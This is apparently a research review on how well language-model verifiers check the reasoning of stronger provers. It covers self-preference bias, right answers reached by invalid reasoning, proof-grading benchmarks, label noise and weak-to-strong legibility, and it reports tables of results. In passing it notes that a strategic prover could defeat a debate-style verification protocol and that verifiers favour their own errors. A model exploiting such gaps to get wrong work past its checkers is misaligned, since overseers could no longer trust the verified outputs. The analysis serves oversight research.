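The linear relationship between solving and checking was strongest for medium problems, those with average pass rates between 40% and 50%, where the correlation was above 0.9. Even on these problems, better solvers were only modestly better at checking. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of the medium maths problems and checked solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% of them reached about 70%.

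On hard problems, with pass rates between 10% and 30%, more capable models were little better at checking solutions. Balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% in maths and stayed flat in the other two domains. On the easier half of this range, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had the pass rates of 60% and 40% mentioned earlier, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

"Hard" here means hard for these 15 models, and a more capable verifier may still be able to check solutions to these problems. Even the best of the 15 failed on many of them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier must reach a certain level of capability before its checking improves, and a newer model that solves nearly all of these problems might be past that level.

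Pass rates are a limited measure of the capability gap, because solving a problem doesn't require finding the flaw in someone else's careful but mistaken argument. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved almost all of the easiest problems, so their pass rates showed no gap, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar benefits as verifiers on the hardest problems, on the easiest ones and with strong provers, because neither helped much in these cases. Zhou and colleagues point out that each added at most about 10 points to accuracy.

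### Blind spots within a model family

Some of the fall from 68% to 17% may be because the verifier and the stronger prover are both Qwen models, while the weaker prover is not. Zhou and colleagues did not study the effect of model family. Verifiers from other families also did worse with strong provers, so the general pattern still holds.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, comparing how well they checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from different families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from different families. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those from different families.

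This does not yet prove that models favour their own mistakes, because a strong model that checks itself also faces a strong prover, whose errors are harder for anyone to catch. In a more informative second test, Lu and colleagues measured how similar two models' solutions were by turning the text into lists of numbers and comparing them. Both within and across model families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from provers whose solutions resembled their own.

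*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations directly, using questions about medical images. Six models each checked the same set of wrong answers, which came from all six, without knowing which model had written each one. Even after adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A verifier that accepted 30% of comparable wrong answers by other models would accept 50% of its own at the lowest ratio and 79% at the highest.

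A verifier that solves the problem and compares answers would behave this way, because a model that has made a mistake once is likely to make it again. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason self-checking helps little. Newer models already check their work as they go, so the errors that remain are the ones their own checking has missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

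Whatever the cause, a false positive rate measured on one prover's errors does not carry over to another's. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that researchers must measure the rate on errors made by the prover they intend to use, not on errors they insert themselves or take from other models. It also shows why repeated checks may not help. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a particular wrong solution in one check. The share of wrong solutions that pass $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$ over all wrong solutions, and the solutions with the highest $\alpha$ dominate that average.

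Two verifiers can both accept 30% of wrong solutions in a single round of checking but give very different results over repeated checks. If the first has a 30% chance of accepting any wrong solution on each check, only 0.2% of wrong solutions pass five checks in a row. If the second always accepts a quarter of wrong solutions and has about a 7% chance of accepting each of the rest, 25% pass all five.

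Adding different verifiers has the same weakness if they miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

### When the verifier does not know the subject

Verification also helps less when there is no reasoning to inspect. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic puzzles and maths than on questions of general or specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

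*Trust but Verify* tested pairs of newer models on questions of this kind. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims that the verifier can check separately. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover must then defend that claim or change its answer. After 12 verifier turns without a decision, the attempt counts as a rejection. An answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

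The two benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects at expert level. The paper reports the share of answers accepted and the accuracy of both the accepted and the remaining answers. The true and false positive rates in the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Benchmark | Prover / verifier | Accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest | True positive rate | False positive rate |
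|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 84% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 54% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 59% | 27% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / GPT-5.5-pro | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 78% | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 23% | 33% |
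| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | 69% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 67% | 39% |

The collapse on Humanity's Last Exam affected only the two weaker pairs. When Haiku checked Sonnet, accepted answers were 7.1 points less accurate than the rest, because Haiku accepted a third of the wrong answers and less than a quarter of the right ones. When Sonnet checked Opus, it accepted about two thirds of both the right and the wrong answers. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were still 27.9 points more accurate than the rest.

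Part of the drop for Sonnet and Haiku comes only from the harder exam having fewer right answers. If Haiku had kept the GPQA rates in the table, 84% and 52%, while Sonnet was right on 20.1% of questions, accepted answers would have been about 21 points more accurate than the rest. Fewer right answers therefore account for the fall from 32 points to 21, and Haiku's worse judgement accounts for the fall from 21 to −7. This supports the paper's explanation that Haiku challenged claims it half recognised and accepted those it could not assess at all.

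The paper goes too far in calling the collapse a warning that needs no answer key. Measuring the accuracy of the accepted and rejected answers requires knowing the right answers, so a user would first have to test the pair on questions with known answers from the same subject.

The rates also change how to interpret the two Gemini rows. The paper says Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, rejected right and wrong answers at about the same rate, but it rejected 41% of the right ones and 73% of the wrong ones. Replacing it with GPT-5.5-pro widened the accuracy difference from 6.6 to 17.3 points. The paper attributes this to longer, tougher questioning, which averaged 14.3 rounds instead of 1.9. But the false positive rate hardly changed. The improvement came from accepting more right answers, and GPT-5.5-pro's run allowed up to six attempts per question, each a new chance to pass. Neither false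 positive rate is precise, because there were only 11 wrong answers in one run and 14 in the other.

The Sonnet and Haiku figures on GPQA are also uncertain, because an appendix reports different results for what appears to be the same set-up. In the appendix, 54.5% of answers were accepted and 93.5% of those were correct, which implies a false positive rate of 14% instead of 52%. With those rates, the expected difference on Humanity's Last Exam would have been even larger, so the case against Haiku there holds whichever run is right.

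Results also varied by subject. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted maths answers were 49.1 points more accurate than the rest, while accepted engineering answers were 24.3 points less accurate, though there were only 25 engineering questions. All of these figures assume that the prover defends the answer it believes is best. According to the paper, a strategic prover could defeat the protocol.

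### Newer models as proof checkers

Proofs remove the possibility of comparing final answers, because the verifier has to judge the argument. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked recent models to judge 888 proofs of university-level theorems, written by models and graded by mathematicians. They also had the models write proofs of their own, which a specially trained verifier marked. Here are five of the models, in order of how well they wrote undergraduate-level proofs:

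| Model | Score for writing proofs | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 64.5 | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 96.4% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 82.5% | 33.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover of the five and accepted the most invalid proofs. GLM-5.2 was the weakest prover and accepted about half as many invalid proofs. Opus was partly more lenient, since it also accepted the most valid proofs, but its balanced accuracy was lower, at 67% against 75% for GLM-5.2. A developer who chose between these two by proving ability would have picked the one that was worse at catching errors.

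The invalid proofs were unusually hard to spot because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. This removed obvious failures, so the false positive rates would probably be lower on an ordinary sample of wrong proofs.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, reported higher balanced accuracy on human-graded olympiad-level proofs, with averages from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same Gemini model scored 71.5% on Kong and colleagues' proofs. The two studies used different proofs, instructions and reasoning settings, so a verifier's score in one is weak evidence of how it would do in the other.

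The smaller models' main weakness was soundness. On average they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the leading models did, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative, though the usual term is false positive.) In some cases, the small verifier repeated the proof's faulty step and accepted it. In others, it identified a gap, supplied the missing argument and accepted the proof as if it had included that argument.

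The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One strict step-by-step prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by about 27 points, more than twice the difference between the best and worst models, because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues then searched for better prompts. One asks the verifier to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial, so the verifier's tendency to fill gaps helps it find them. They combined 12 checks using eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the checks passed it. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% without changing the model.

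## Right answers with invalid reasoning

Most of the experiments described so far counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key, but the checkers often had a different task. In the 45-second test, for example, Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge the whole solution and told them they didn't need to solve the problem themselves.

How much this mismatch matters depends on how often right answers come with invalid reasoning. A person has to read every step to measure this in ordinary prose, but a program can check the steps in artificial problems.

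### Solutions that a program can check

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

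The generator keeps a record of every quantity and of the other quantities needed to compute it. A written solution, or *trace*, defines one quantity per sentence, so a program can compare each sentence with the record. A trace is valid if it passes four checks:

- It defines every symbol before using it.
- It computes each quantity from exactly the inputs in the record.
- Its arithmetic is right.
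- It ends with the quantity in the question.

The checking program ignores which operation combines the inputs, so a trace it marks as valid can still end in a wrong answer. In one case, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. On problems that need 20 operations, 4% of the traces that passed had wrong answers.

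Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. The models differed only in the solutions they were trained on. Some were trained on valid traces, others on traces whose opening sentences had their words and symbols shuffled together into a single block, and a third group on *swapped* traces from unrelated problems. One model was trained to give only the answer.

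| Training solutions | Right answers, up to 15 operations | Right answers, 15 | Right answers, 20 | Right answers, 23 | Traces that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 98.8% at 15, 80.2% at 20, 42.4% at 23 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% | None |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% | None |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% | None |
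| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% | None |
| Answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% | No traces |

With 10% of the sentences shuffled, the model was as accurate at every level as the one trained on valid traces, but none of its traces passed the program's check. That result makes the traces sound worse than they were, because the program gives them the same verdict as a trace about a different problem. The model wrote an unreadable opening, then ordinary sentences for the rest of the solution. The shuffled opening was about 21% of the training text, more than the 10% label suggests, because the researchers shuffled whole sentences. A reader could follow the later steps but couldn't check the values they started from.

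The swapped model wrote about problems other than the one it was asked. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote a few lines about canned peas and chicken wings, then gave the right answer. It averaged 81.7%, but most of the problems were short, and the answer-only model, which wrote no reasoning, averaged 87.6%. On problems longer than those in training, the swapped model scored barely above the 15% or so it would get by always answering 0. Shuffled traces were more useful: with 30% of sentences shuffled, the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, three times as many as the answer-only model. Text can therefore help a model reach the right answer without giving a reader a derivation to check.

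### How a right answer survives a wrong step

The model trained only on valid traces is the more important case, because nobody would deliberately train a useful model on scrambled solutions. The share of its right answers that had invalid traces rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Two further training runs, one twice as long, gave similar shares at 23 operations.

Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at that level, 366 had faults that a program could find in the trace alone, mostly text that it could not parse. The other 384 had faults that the program could find only by comparing the trace with the problem. Nearly all of these used a wrong input. In 234 of them the mistake left the value unchanged, usually because the wrong input happened to have the same value as the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the effect of the mistake.

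Invalid reasoning is unusually likely to reach the right answer in iGSM. A quantity has only 23 possible values, so coincidences are common, and a product with a zero factor is zero whatever the other factors are. The program is also stricter than a teacher would be. The manatee problem states that there are as many salivary glands as manatees, so a reader could justify adding 21 manatees instead of 21 glands, but the program rejects a solution that does this. The 31.6% is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary mathematics, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to leading models.

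Ordinary solutions contain other kinds of errors that happen to leave the final answer right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value. Another model divides by $x$ without ruling out zero, but $x$ turns out to be 2. The paper uses the term *miracle step* for a correct expression that suddenly appears after confused working. On olympiad problems, experts in *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found models testing a few cases and answering with whatever worked, without explaining why nothing else could.

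Right answers with invalid reasoning can be very common. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues had mathematics graduate students read DeepSeek-R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to 146 competition problems. Both models were trained on final answers. The answers were right 80.1% of the time, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning, so about half of the right answers came from unsound arguments. On the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, 13 of 31 answers were right and none had sound reasoning.

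*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found smaller losses with other models. When it also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. All of these models were old by 2026. The range from 8% to 50% reflects differences in problems and strictness as well as models, so no single correction would fix the labels in other studies. But these losses do show that the effect in iGSM is not due only to remainders and zeros.

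### Error rates with two sets of labels

Suppose 800 solutions have the right answer, but 80 of them reach it by invalid reasoning. A perfect checker of reasoning accepts the other 720. If every solution whose answer matches the answer key is labeled correct, the checker's measured true positive rate is 720/800, or 90%. The missing 10% is an error in the labels, which count the 80 invalid solutions as correct.

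A verifier could ignore the reasoning, solve every problem correctly itself and accept any solution whose answer matches its own. It would accept all 800 solutions.

| | Perfect checker of reasoning | Perfect comparer of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions accepted | 720 | 800 |
| True positive rate, answer labels | 90% | 100% |
| False positive rate, answer labels | 0% | 0% |
| True positive rate, reasoning labels | 100% | 100% |
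| False positive rate, reasoning labels | 0% | 80 of 280, or 29% |

When verifiers are scored against answer labels, the verifier that doesn't check the reasoning appears better. A developer who chose verifiers by this score would therefore reject the one that could catch a bad argument.

The iGSM results include a real example of the first column. If we treat the trace-checking program as a verifier and score it against the answer key, its true positive rate is 99.5% at 15 operations, 92.5% at 20 and 68.4% at 23, even though the program applied the same rules throughout. A researcher with only the answer key would conclude that the verifier becomes too strict on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language-model verifiers, and part of it may have the same cause.

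The mismatch between judging reasoning and scoring by answers also makes comparisons between provers unfair. In a balanced set, if a fifth of a prover's right answers have invalid reasoning, a perfect judge of reasoning gets a checking accuracy of 90%. If the share is one in fifty, the same judge gets 99%. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only prover was never rewarded for its reasoning, so it may well have had the higher share. Some of the fall in human accuracy on its solutions could then come from checkers who followed their instructions and rejected invalid reasoning. People could measure how much by labelling the reasoning in a sample of the solutions, with no time limit.

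Right answers can also be labelled wrong, because the reference answer is faulty or because the software fails to recognise a right answer in an unfamiliar form. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a widely used answer-matching program had marked wrong, and two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. When a verifier accepts a right answer that has been labelled wrong, the result looks like a false positive.

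### Telling checking from solving

Comparing answers is a reasonable way to verify when the verifier can solve the problem, but it is useless when only the prover can, which is the situation checkability research is meant for. A verifier's score on a benchmark with answer labels doesn't show whether it compared answers or checked the reasoning, but several kinds of test could.

The simplest way to test whether a verifier checks reasoning is to keep only solutions with right answers and have it judge which have valid reasoning. A verifier that only compares answers, even perfectly, accepts them all, so its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. One part of the Open Proof Corpus contains only solutions with right answers, because Dekoninck and colleagues kept generating solutions to each of those problems until one had the right answer.

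Researchers can also change a step without changing the answer. In iGSM, they could replace one input with an unrelated one of the same value. A verifier that accepts both versions has missed the error. Because the two versions would have the same length, style and final answer, a verifier that rejects only the altered one must have responded to the changed step. For ordinary mathematics, someone would have to write the altered versions by hand.

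Proof problems avoid the difficulty because they have no final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly such problems, partly to prevent a verifier from relying on an answer memorized in training. One verifier scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench, an older benchmark made up mostly of problems with a single answer, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. This drop would be expected if the verifier had relied on answers in ProcessBench, but the new problems were also harder and stronger models wrote the solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

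Asking a verifier to locate the first mistake tests more directly whether it checks the reasoning, because a verifier that has only detected a wrong answer has no basis for choosing a particular step.

### Verifiers against step-by-step labels

Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled 1,860 steps. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and each solution went through three rounds of review. A step counted as wrong if it contained an error or relied on an earlier error, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. By this standard, 42 solutions were correct and 158 were flawed.

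| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 81% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 98% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 98% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 98% | 84% |

The weaker verifiers accepted nearly everything. The figures for whole solutions are lower than those for wrong steps because a single rejected step causes the whole solution to be rejected, even if the solution is correct.

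GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 107 of those. It therefore misplaced the first mistake in more than a quarter of its correct rejections. Experts may also disagree about which step went wrong first in some of these cases. Even so, a prover using this feedback to repair its proof would often start with the wrong step.

Pandit and colleagues take another result as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. The three models that wrote the solutions also checked their own, and on most problems they labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weak evidence, because a verifier that accepted every step without checking would label as large a share correctly as had been written correctly. To exceed that share, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

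Lenient checking appears in newer work too. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses one check for the final answer and another for whether the reasoning justifies it. GPT-5.4's verdict differed from these checks in 17 cases, and manual inspection found GPT-5.4 correct in 13 of them. In ten of the 13, the reasoning check had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

### When the labellers disagree

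Replacing answer keys with expert judgements brings in the experts' own errors. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, to mark 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability $e$, then

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.904,$$

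which gives an error rate of about 5% per judge.

The true error rate is probably above 5%, because that figure assumes the judges miss errors independently, and they probably don't. Most of their disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that is easy for one expert to overlook is easy for another. When both miss it, they agree on the wrong label.

Wrong labels also limit the score a verifier can get. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect verifier would score 95%. GPT-5 scored up to 90.8% on these proofs, which the researchers describe as on a par with people. If its mistakes were independent of the judges' mistakes, its true error rate would be about 5%, roughly half the 9.2% implied by its score. If it tended to miss the same errors as the judges, the score would overstate its accuracy.

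Graders agree less often on a finer scale. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models agreed with the expert grades as well as the experts agreed with each other. Dekoninck and colleagues' judges had only two grades to choose from, which leaves far less room for small differences than eight, so the 58% doesn't mean that these experts were less careful.

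Researchers who plant errors know where each one is and how many points to deduct for it, so the label doesn't depend entirely on a grader noticing the error. Pandit and colleagues avoided planted errors because they may differ from natural ones. Testing a verifier on both kinds would be more informative than testing it on either alone.

Experts can also disagree about what a proof should establish. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark built from research in theoretical computer science, experts agreed 86% of the time on a paper's core claim, 90% on how to state it precisely in words, and 93% on proofs in a formal language. Even with a formal proof, people have to decide whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

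The labels are so noisy that small differences between verifiers mean little. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap, openly available judges matched leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost, but it did not name a best judge because the top model changed from one benchmark to the next. The rule for combining verdicts had a more consistent effect. Requiring a unanimous vote for acceptance raised precision, while a simple majority accepted more of the valid proofs.

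## How far a partial solution helps a weaker model

Labelling reasoning step by step takes experts, who sometimes disagree. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure legibility by giving a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and having it finish the problem. No one has to judge the reasoning, so the only label needed is the correct final answer. If the weak model can finish the problem from a short opening, the opening presumably contained something it could use.

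### First-order and second-order transfer

For each trace, the weak model receives the first three sentences, then the first six, and so on up to the whole trace. Each time, it continues from where the text stops and gives an answer. Roytburg and colleagues sort these cuts into 50 bins according to how far through the trace they fall, so each bin covers 2% of the trace. Let $s_b$ be the share of right answers from the cuts in bin $b$, and $B$ the number of bins that contain at least one cut. *First-order transfer utility* is the average success rate over the bins:

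$$T_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} s_b.$$

*Second-order transfer utility* describes where in the trace the help arrives. For each trace, the researchers find the earliest cut from which the weak model gets the right answer. If $q_b$ is the share of traces whose earliest success falls in bin $b$, the measure is the entropy of these shares:

$$T_2 = -\sum_{b} q_b \log q_b.$$

The entropy is zero when every trace starts to help at the same point, and highest when the starting points are spread evenly over the bins. The published values are percentages, apparently of the highest possible entropy.

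Here is an invented example with two traces and only five bins:

| Share of the trace given | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | First-order utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | 80% |
| Trace B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 20% |

Trace A might set out the right method early, while trace B tries several methods that fail and solves the problem in its last lines. Their earliest successes fall in two different bins, so the entropy is $\log 2$, which is 43% of the maximum, $\log 5$. The second-order utility would be zero whether both traces had first helped at 40% or both at 100%, so it doesn't show whether help comes early or late.

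Second-order utility also correlates at −0.91 with trace length across the models. The binning may explain much of this correlation. If the weak model succeeds at the first cut in traces of 10, 12, 15 and 20 sentences, those cuts fall at 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, in four different bins. In traces of 150 sentences or more, the first cut always falls in the first bin. First-order utility, or *transfer* for short, is therefore the more informative measure.

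### Accurate models with unhelpful traces

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 traces from 12 openly available models released in 2025. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options) and the LSAT (logic questions from the American law-school admission test). They measured transfer only on traces that had reached the right answer. The main weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion. These two and a third, OLMo-3-7B, generated about 6.4 million completions.

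These are the averages over the three datasets for eight of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 61.2% | 4,300 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 60.3% | 5,700 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 56.9% | 4,800 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 52.5% | 3,800 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 45.1% | 700 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 43.6% | 2,100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 43.0% | 1,500 |
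| Magistral-Small | 62% | 41.8% | 1,000 |

GPT-OSS-120B ranks first of the 12 models in accuracy but eleventh in transfer. Eleventh place is not much worse than seventh, because the models ranked seventh to twelfth in transfer are only 3.3 points apart. The gap between this group and the top four is larger.

Across all 36 model-dataset combinations, accuracy and transfer have a rank correlation of −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training makes traces effective for strong models but opaque to weak ones. However, most of the correlation comes from pooling the datasets. The models averaged 83% accuracy and 45% transfer on MATH, but 50% accuracy and 55% transfer on GPQA, where transfer is higher partly because a weak model can guess one answer in four correctly. These differences between datasets would alone produce a negative correlation. Within each dataset, the published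 scores give correlations of only −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

The reported confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36 comes from resampling the traces of the same 12 models. It therefore shows how precisely the correlation is known for those models, but doesn't show what correlation another set of models would give.

The limit of 8,192 tokens for each model's reasoning and answer may also have lowered the accuracy of some models with high transfer. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got 29% right, so the limit probably cut off many of its attempts. The safer conclusion is that accuracy doesn't guarantee transfer. On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B solves 96% of the problems but its transfer is 35%, and Kimi-K2 solves 93% but its transfer is 60%.

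### Length, leaked answers and the choice of weak model

The four models with the highest transfer also wrote some of the longest traces. Transfer and length have a correlation of 0.69 over the 36 combinations, and between 0.69 and 0.83 within datasets. Roytburg and colleagues therefore used a regression to remove the part of transfer that length predicts. The remainder still correlated at 0.73 with the original scores, which they take as evidence that transfer contains information beyond length.

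This check can't support that conclusion. In a linear regression, a variable always has a correlation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ with its own remainder, where $r$ is its correlation with the predictor. If $r$ is 0.685, the correlation with the remainder is 0.73 even if the remainder is noise. Showing that the remainder is more than noise requires testing whether it predicts something else, such as how well a verifier checks the traces.

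Transfer also favours long traces because it compares equal shares of each trace. On GPQA, a tenth of a Kimi-K2 trace is about 500 tokens, while a tenth of a GPT-OSS-120B trace is about 126. Roytburg and colleagues got similar rankings when they cut the GPQA traces by tokens instead of sentences, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.80 for the two weak models, but each cut was still a percentage of the trace's length. Giving the weak model the first 500 tokens of every trace could produce a different ranking, since on MATH that would be most of an average GPT-OSS-120B solution.

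Both comparisons are valid, but for different readers. Percentages are enough for someone who wants to know whether a prover spreads its reasoning out in small steps. A human checker with only 45 seconds needs the token counts, because a 5,000-token trace is hard to check in that time however well it is laid out.

A weak model can also succeed by copying an answer that the trace has already stated. Roytburg and colleagues used text patterns on MATH, and a language model on GPQA and the LSAT, to find where each answer first appeared. The answer appeared before the halfway point in 10% to 16% of the correct traces. When they removed the cuts that contained the answer, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on the LSAT.

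Kimi-K2 changed the most, falling from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. Much of its apparent legibility on those datasets therefore came from stating the answer early. GPT-OSS-120B remained near the bottom, so leaked answers don't explain its low score. Some leaks probably remain, because the MATH detector missed about a quarter of the leaks in a hand-labelled sample.

The choice of weak model matters less. Rankings from Phi and Llama correlated at 0.80 to 0.96, and rankings from much stronger recipients, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, correlated with Phi's at 0.74 to 0.93. Provers did somewhat better when the recipient came from their own family. When Qwen2.5-14B finished the MATH problems, provers built on Qwen models rose an average of two places. A developer who wants a ranking can probably use any small model from an unrelated family.

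### Does transfer predict error detection?

Finishing a correct solution and spotting an incorrect one are different tasks, so Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces from models with high transfer are easier to check. They gave a weak verifier a problem and a whole trace, and asked it to reply yes if all the reasoning was correct and no if it found a mistake. To make wrong traces with *injected* errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro put one mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. Wrong traces with *natural* errors came from problems that most of the models had failed.

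They count a wrong trace as the positive case, which reverses the usual convention for a verifier that accepts correct solutions. Their *precision* is therefore the share of rejected traces that are wrong. Their *recall* is the share of wrong traces that the verifier rejects, which is the true negative rate under the usual convention.

On MATH with injected errors, transfer had a correlation of 0.90 with the precision of Phi's rejections, and 0.84 after controlling for length, so the part of transfer that length doesn't explain isn't just noise. But this precision mostly reflects completeness, because it falls when the verifier rejects correct traces. Phi hardly ever rejected Kimi-K2's correct traces, and its precision for that model was 100%. For GPT-OSS-20B it was 85.8%, which would mean Phi rejected about 12% of the correct traces if there were equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

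The counterpart of soundness is recall, whose correlation with transfer was weaker, at 0.62 for injected errors and 0.71 for natural ones. Subtracting recall from one gives the false positive rate. These are Phi's rates for six provers, with those that have the highest MATH transfer first:

| Prover | MATH, injected | MATH, natural | LSAT, injected | GPQA, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 12% | 27% | 74% | 100% |
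| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 19% | 68% | 98% |
| QwQ-32B | 25% | 16% | 67% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25% | 48% | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Magistral-Small | 30% | 47% | 64% | 76% |

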